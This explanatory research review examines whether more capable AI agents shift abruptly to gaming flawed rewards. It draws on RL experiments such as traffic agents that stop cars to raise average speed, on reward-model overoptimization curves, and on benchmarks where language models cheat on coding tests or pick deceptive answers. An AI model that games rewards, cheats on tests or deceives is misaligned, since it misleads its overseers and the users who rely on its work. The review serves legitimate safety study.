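Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the first systematic test of whether greater ability can make an agent's behaviour abruptly worse. They trained agents on a proxy reward, then scored them on the true reward, which measures what the designers actually want and which the proxy stands in for.

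Pan and colleagues tested agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these environments. Their main measure of ability was the size of the agent's neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

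| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Does true reward fall as networks grow? | Is the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | no | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | yes | yes |
| Traffic | rewards average speed, not short journeys | yes | yes |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | yes | yes |
| COVID-19 | gives health too little weight | no | no |
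| COVID-19 | ignores political cost | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | penalises jerky movement too little | no | no |
| Riverraid | adds a penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Insulin | counts health risk, not cost | yes | no |

### The car that never merges

In one of the traffic cases, cars from a slip road have to merge onto a highway. Software that imitates human drivers controls most of the cars, and the trained agent controls the rest. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks merge their cars and slow the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stop their cars on the slip road. The average speed rises because the highway flows freely, but the average journey gets longer because some passengers are stuck.

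In a simplified version, suppose 20 cars are on the highway at 20 metres per second and one car is waiting to join at the same speed. If it stops for good, the average speed of all 21 cars is about 19.05. If it merges and slows each of the others by s metres per second, the average is about 20 − 0.95s. Stopping therefore gives a higher proxy reward only if merging would slow the others by more than 1 metre per second. An agent that merges more skilfully has less reason to stop, so it isn't obvious that greater ability should favour stopping.

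In the COVID-19 case, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see many infections. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but it would have been politically damaging. In the insulin case, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk by giving more insulin, but the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. True reward fell in the insulin case without a sudden shift.

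Pan and colleagues varied three other kinds of ability, each in one environment. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not lowered it. In the traffic simulation, letting the agent choose its acceleration more finely lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward roughly constant. In the COVID-19 simulation, more testing for infections slightly lowered the true reward and again had little effect on the proxy.

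### A kink or a jump?

When a maximiser switches between options at a tie, its own reward should have a kink but no jump. But at the four sudden shifts, Pan and colleagues report that the proxy reward being maximised rose rapidly while the true reward fell. An ordinary switch at a tie would produce the fall in true reward without the rapid rise in proxy reward.

One possible explanation is that a larger network can represent a policy that a smaller one can't, so the policy becomes available all at once, as the shortcut does when the courier's permit arrives.

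The agents may also have switched late, like the couriers whose slow learning delayed their switch until their success rate was about 0.9275. At that rate, the shortcut was worth 0.10 more than the safe road, so the average payoff jumped by 0.10 between couriers of almost equal skill. If a trained agent's reward jumps, the agent didn't switch promptly at a tie, but it may have switched late.

A third possibility is that the rise was steep but continuous. For five of the tasks, Pan and colleagues assembled collections of 10 to 23 policies. If the network sizes in each collection grew by a constant factor, that factor would be roughly 1.2 to 2.8, which leaves room for a gradual change between one size and the next. The collections also leave out policies that one author had labelled ambiguous rather than acceptable or problematic, and these are the most likely to lie in between.

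Chance differences between training runs may also have affected the results. Pan and colleagues averaged the true reward of each policy in these collections over 5 to 32 simulated episodes, but they do not describe training several networks of the same size from different random starts. Chance is unlikely to explain a change that appears in many larger networks, but it could shift the apparent threshold.

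The experiment shows that a larger network can earn more proxy reward through behaviour that is much worse for the designers. It gives weaker evidence that the change happens at a sharp threshold, and the rise in proxy reward counts against a simple tie as the cause. The traffic agent with finer control of its acceleration fits a tie better, since its proxy reward barely moved while the true reward fell. However, Pan and colleagues report no sudden shift for that agent.

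They also tested whether software could flag the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. In the merging case with the average-speed proxy, a detector based on the average difference in actions ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector based on the range of the differences did so 71% of the time. A general measure of difference can therefore miss a change that a person would consider drastic, such as stopping on a slip road.

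### Smooth curves from over-optimised rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that true reward can also rise and fall smoothly. They studied language models trained against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to supply the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its predictions and used them as proxies.

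Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. With reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

R = d(α − β ln d),

and with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one, it followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 5 with a true reward of 2.5 and returns to zero at d = 10. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and confirmed it with n up to 60,000. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the height of the peak was predictable.

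*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. The formula fitted these methods well too, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

These curves don't rule out the kind of jumps Pan and colleagues looked for, partly because the horizontal axis, d, measures how far the policy has moved. If the policy jumped, d would jump too, and the graph would have a gap between two points where it might otherwise have shown a sharp drop.

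Best-of-n sampling is also gradual by construction. Suppose the proxy gives its highest score to a bad answer that the model writes once in a thousand attempts. The chance that this answer appears among n answers, and is therefore selected, is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. This reaches 10% at n = 105 and 90% only at about n = 2,300. Averaging over many prompts smooths the curve further, because bad answers become likely at different values of n for different prompts.

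Gao and colleagues tested the effect of ability only briefly, using policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy began with a higher true reward and gained less from optimisation, but true reward peaked at nearly the same distance from the starting point for both. Two sizes are too few to show whether there is a threshold. Gao and colleagues also warn that more capable models might manipulate the proxy deliberately, perhaps with abrupt changes that break these trends.

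Gao and colleagues did find one threshold, in the amount of data used to train the proxy. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted preferences hardly better than chance, and above that number they improved with more data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the amount of data affects the true reward.

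### One picture for both results

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric account that allows for both a smooth curve and a jump. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The paper uses the linear program over expected visits, in which each reward function is a direction and the best policy is the corner furthest in that direction.

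Suppose a hectare of wheat on the farm earns 1 and a hectare of vegetables earns 0.9, but the farmer's accounts wrongly record 1.1 for vegetables. The farmer starts with 2 hectares of each and always changes the plan in the direction that raises recorded earnings fastest. Both crops expand until the land runs out, at about 4.9 hectares of wheat and 5.1 of vegetables. By then true earnings have risen from 3.8 to 9.49. Vegetables still earn more than wheat in the accounts, so the farmer replaces wheat with vegetables until labour runs out, at 3 hectares of wheat and 7 of vegetables. True earnings have then fallen to 9.30.

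If the accounts value vegetables at 0.99 instead, the farmer turns the other way when the land runs out and ends at (10, 0), with true earnings of 10. The small change from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore moves the final plan to a different corner. But for any given figure, true earnings change continuously as the plan moves toward its corner, whether or not they fall at the end.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small grids, trees and randomly generated decision processes. In each run, they made ten proxies by mixing increasing amounts of a second, random reward into the true reward. They then computed policies for each proxy with less and less randomness. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as randomness decreased. When the angle between the proxy and the true reward passed a critical size, the final policy could jump to a different corner.

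So behaviour can change smoothly as optimisation of one proxy increases, and still jump when the proxy changes. This explains how Gao and colleagues could find smooth curves even though the best policy can jump. It doesn't directly explain the sudden shifts in Pan and colleagues' agents, because enlarging a network isn't the same as lowering the temperature or changing the reward.

Karwowski and colleagues also use the geometry to calculate when to stop optimising to avoid the fall, given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Their rule would stop the farmer when the land runs out. This avoids the drop from 9.49 to 9.30 if the figure in the accounts is 1.1, but gives up about 0.5 if it is 0.99. In their experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

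### Slightly different rewards for a large language model

Xu proved that a tiny change in reward can flip the best policy at a tie, and looked for this effect in a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. The training used three kinds of prompt, on safety, human values and general tasks, each with its own reward model. Xu trained a second model after slightly modifying the safety reward, and a third after removing about 200 of the original prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes noticeably shifted the results on safety and human-values benchmarks that differed from the training data.

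The removed prompts are a natural place to look for ties, since a refusal and a helpful answer may earn nearly the same total there. But the experiment can't distinguish a jump from a steep but continuous change. Xu says only that the reward was modified slightly, not how much this changed the score of a typical answer. If it moved many scores by a tenth, a large change in behaviour would be unsurprising even without a tie.

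Xu also compares only one trained model per condition, so we don't know how much two models trained with identical rewards would differ. A second training framework gave similar results, which suggests that the training is fairly repeatable, but Xu acknowledges that noise in training commonly makes runs differ.

Xu could run a stronger test by applying the full change to the safety reward, then a half, a quarter and an eighth of it, with several runs at each size. If behaviour varies continuously with the reward, the change in behaviour would also shrink towards zero, whereas if two options were exactly tied before the change, a fully trained maximiser would switch completely at every size.

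Xu also cites an experiment in which Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to reason for a length stated in the prompt. A correct answer earned 1, and each token above or below the requested length reduced the reward by 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens reduced it by 0.3. The model learned to match the requested length, and its behaviour changed gradually with the target. Because the range of lengths is nearly continuous, a small change in the request moves the best length slightly, much as changing the government's quota moved the farmer's best plan.

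### Making honest work pay less

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two language models, with about 3 and 4 billion parameters, on programming problems in an environment that also let them cheat. Successful cheating earned the same reward as a correct solution. Both models first tried to cheat and mostly failed, then tried to solve the problems honestly, and finally went back to cheating, this time successfully. This pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

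Wu and Tang then capped the number of correct solutions that could count in each training update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 out of 256 attempts. The lower the cap, the sooner cheating took over in both models. But when the problems were easier, the 4-billion-parameter model kept solving them honestly and never went back to cheating.

This is rare evidence from a payoff changed in steps, but it mainly concerns when the switch happens during training. The options were far from tied on the harder problems. Models trained without the chance to cheat solved only about 15% and 7% of the test problems, so reliable cheating earned much more reward than honest work. With that gap, a learner should end up cheating at every limit, and the limit mostly affects how long honest solutions can still influence the policy.

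In another test, Wu and Tang penalised answers when the model's internal activity resembled a pattern associated with taking shortcuts. Raising the strength of the penalty from 1 to 2 cut cheating by the 4-billion-parameter model from 84.0% to 24.9%, and stronger penalties made little further difference. Cheating may fall suddenly at some strength between 1 and 2, or gradually across that range, which could be checked by testing smaller steps.

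*Countdown-Code* (2026) also found that larger penalties during training reduced cheating more. The 7-billion-parameter model was tested on two sets of programming problems it had not trained on. As the penalty rose, its cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on the other. These rates are averages over many problems, so they could hide abrupt switches on individual problems.

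Training details matter as well as rewards. *SimHack* (2026) found that the same starting model can follow markedly different paths into cheating under different training recipes. It uses a few reference runs to predict when cheating will begin under a new recipe, before that training starts. If the starting model doesn't determine when cheating begins, a graph of cheating against ability alone can't show a universal threshold.

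### Do more capable models cheat more?

Comparisons between finished models don't show that cheating rises once ability passes a simple threshold. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave AI systems 154 difficult programming problems in a setting where they could get credit without solving them. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less. Across all ten models in the main comparison, cheating showed no significant trend with release date.

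*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 larger tasks, from a small data parser to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked features separately, but not tests that checked whether the features worked together. Almost every model did well on the visible tests. More capable models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, though it never disappeared.

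Zhao and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of cheating, but an honest agent that can't make the parts of a large program work together would also fail the hidden tests. Some of the decline may therefore come from greater skill rather than less cheating. They also measured capability coarsely, by scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

The gap grew with task size. The 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

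In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) built text games with planted opportunities to cheat, so that software could record each use with certainty. They ran five models on three games at five levels of difficulty, with ten attempts for each combination. Cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most models and games. But with only ten attempts, a true rate of 50% will often appear as anything from 30% to 70%, so the graphs can't show whether any model switched abruptly to cheating between one difficulty level and the next.

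Roth and colleagues also tested twelve models on a wider set of 21 games. The table shows six of the models. The middle column is the share of games each model won when it didn't cheat, a rough measure of ability.

| Model | Games won without cheating | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.3% | 9.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.9% | 25.9% |
| o3 | 56.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 8.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.7% | 28.5% |
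| Gemma 4 31B | 39.6% | 9.0% |

Across all twelve models, the correlation between the two columns is only about 0.3, and it drops to about 0.1 without Gemma, the weakest player. The rates also depend heavily on the kind of opportunity. GLM-5.1 took one kind in 60% of its trials and another in about 6%.

Differences in training are one reason ability predicts so little. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a closely related model that had gone through reinforcement learning. R1-Zero cheated substantially more on the same tasks. Models that differ in ability usually differ in training too, so either could cause a trend across them.

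The payoff gap is another reason, because greater ability can make cheating more likely to succeed but also makes honest work more likely to succeed. Suppose a cheat is worth 0.5 on every problem, after allowing for the risk of getting caught, and a correct solution is worth 1. A maximiser then cheats on exactly those problems where its honest success rate is below 50%. As it improves, it cheats on fewer problems in any fixed set, but if people keep giving it harder ones, its overall rate of cheating may not fall at all. Gabor and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, noting that cheating may have moved to harder tasks than the ones they used.

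On nine of the 154 problems, honest work could go unrewarded because flawed tests rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules. Three commercial coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cheated outright on four, three and two of those nine problems, respectively, and on one, three and one of the other 145. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the difference is large and in the direction expected from the payoff gap.

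### Choice curves from language models

Researchers can also change the payoffs in the prompt without changing the model. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) used a game that attached a stated pain penalty to the option with the most points, or a stated pleasure to a different option. As the stated intensity rose, four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each switched in at least one version of the game from mostly maximising points to mostly avoiding pain or seeking pleasure. Llama 3.1 405B responded more gradually. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity.

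These results are based on what a model chose in most of its answers, so a model that moved from 45% to 55% would cross the same threshold as one that moved from 0% to 100%. There is also no agreed way to convert the stated pains into points, so nobody can calculate in advance where the options should tie.

The tie is easier to locate when the payoffs are money. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine chat models to choose between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. In one type of question, the gamble might offer £10 or nothing, which ties in expected money with a sure £5. When both options were gains or both were losses, the sure amount was within 20% of the tie in about half the questions.

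Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble between 94.3% and 99.9% of the time when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount, and between 0.2% and 10.0% of the time when it was lower. Because so many questions were close to a tie, these figures suggest that the rate of gambling rises steeply near that point. At an exact tie, most models preferred the sure amount and gambled on 11% to 38% of the questions, so they were indifferent only when the gamble's average payoff was slightly higher.

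Other models were much less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gambled 83.5% of the time when the gamble was better and 10.8% when it was worse. For Llama 4 Maverick the figures were 31.9% and 22.8%, so which option was better barely affected its choices. Not every language model switches steeply, then, even when the calculation is simple and both payoffs are stated.

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which the loss from being honest grew in five or six steps. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise of $1,000, $5,000 and so on up to $100,000. The researchers recorded the probabilities each model gave to the honest and deceptive answers. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time, but in the Gemma family the probability of the deceptive answer rose as the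 loss grew.

This comes closer to a real choice curve, because a probability can show a slope that a single answer can't. But each cost tested is 2 to 5 times the previous one, so a sharp switch could easily fall between two of them. The models were also advising on a written dilemma and had nothing to gain themselves.

Yuan and colleagues also found that deceptive answers were less stable than honest ones. Rewording a dilemma, or letting the model reason through it again, often changed a deceptive answer to an honest one but rarely did the reverse. Anyone who plots a choice curve from one wording and one sample per cost might therefore mistake this instability for a threshold.

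Many other tests only switch an incentive on or off. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software work, the rate of active deception was 49.9% with no added incentive, 55.6% with a reward and 68.5% under pressure. The reward lowered the rate for one model, GLM-5.2, from 62.5% to 49.2%. In *DecepEval* (2026), by contrast, incentives produced more deception than pressure did for most models in the main tests. Tests with only two settings can show that an incentive matters, but not whether deception changes gradually or jumps between them.

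### What a decisive experiment needs

To test whether a smooth gain in ability makes a trained agent's choice jump at a tie, an experimenter needs to know where the tie is. The simplest way to find it is to force the agent to use each option and record the rewards. This takes many trials near the tie because the options are almost equal in value there. For the courier at a success rate of 0.92, the shortcut is worth only 0.06 more than the safe road. The standard error of the measured gap would be 0.05 after 1,000 forced trips and about 0.015 after 10,000.

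The experimenter should then raise ability in small steps from below the tie to above it, keeping everything else fixed. In a simulation, the experimenter could set the shortcut's success rate directly, at 21 levels from 0.85 to 0.95. Testing a finite number of levels cannot prove that the curve has a true break, but it can limit how wide a slope might be. If the shortcut's share goes from below 10% to above 90% between neighbouring levels, the change occurs within less than half a percentage point of success rate, which corresponds to a temperature below about 0.006.

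Each level needs several training runs, reported separately, because an average share of 50% could come from couriers who each stick to one road. Half of the runs should start from a policy that favours the safe road and half from one that favours the shortcut. If the two groups still differ near the tie after long training, the starting policy is still affecting the agents' choices. With ten runs of each kind at 21 levels, the experiment needs 420 runs, which is practical for small networks but expensive for large language models.

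Researchers should also record many repeated choices on each input and report the results for each input separately. With these records and the forced payoffs, they can distinguish causes that look alike in an overall average.

| Cause of the change | Payoffs when forced to use each option | Choices on a single input | Average reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt switch at a tie | equal at the switch | jump | kink |
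| Late switch by a slow learner | equal at a lower ability | jump | jump |
| Sudden gain in ability | new option's payoff jumps past the old one's | jump | jump |
| Randomness in each choice | equal near the middle of the change | change gradually | smooth |
| Inputs that differ in difficulty | equal at a different ability for each input | jump | nearly smooth |

The merging-traffic case would be a good place to start, because the simulator takes little compute and it is easy to make the cars stop instead of merging. An experimenter could take an agent with a small network that merges, make its cars stop on the slip road, and record the average speed. If stopping already had a higher payoff than merging, the small network had failed to learn to stop. If stopping had a lower payoff, the experimenter could repeat both measurements on slightly larger networks and see whether the two payoffs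 cross at the network size where the behaviour changes.
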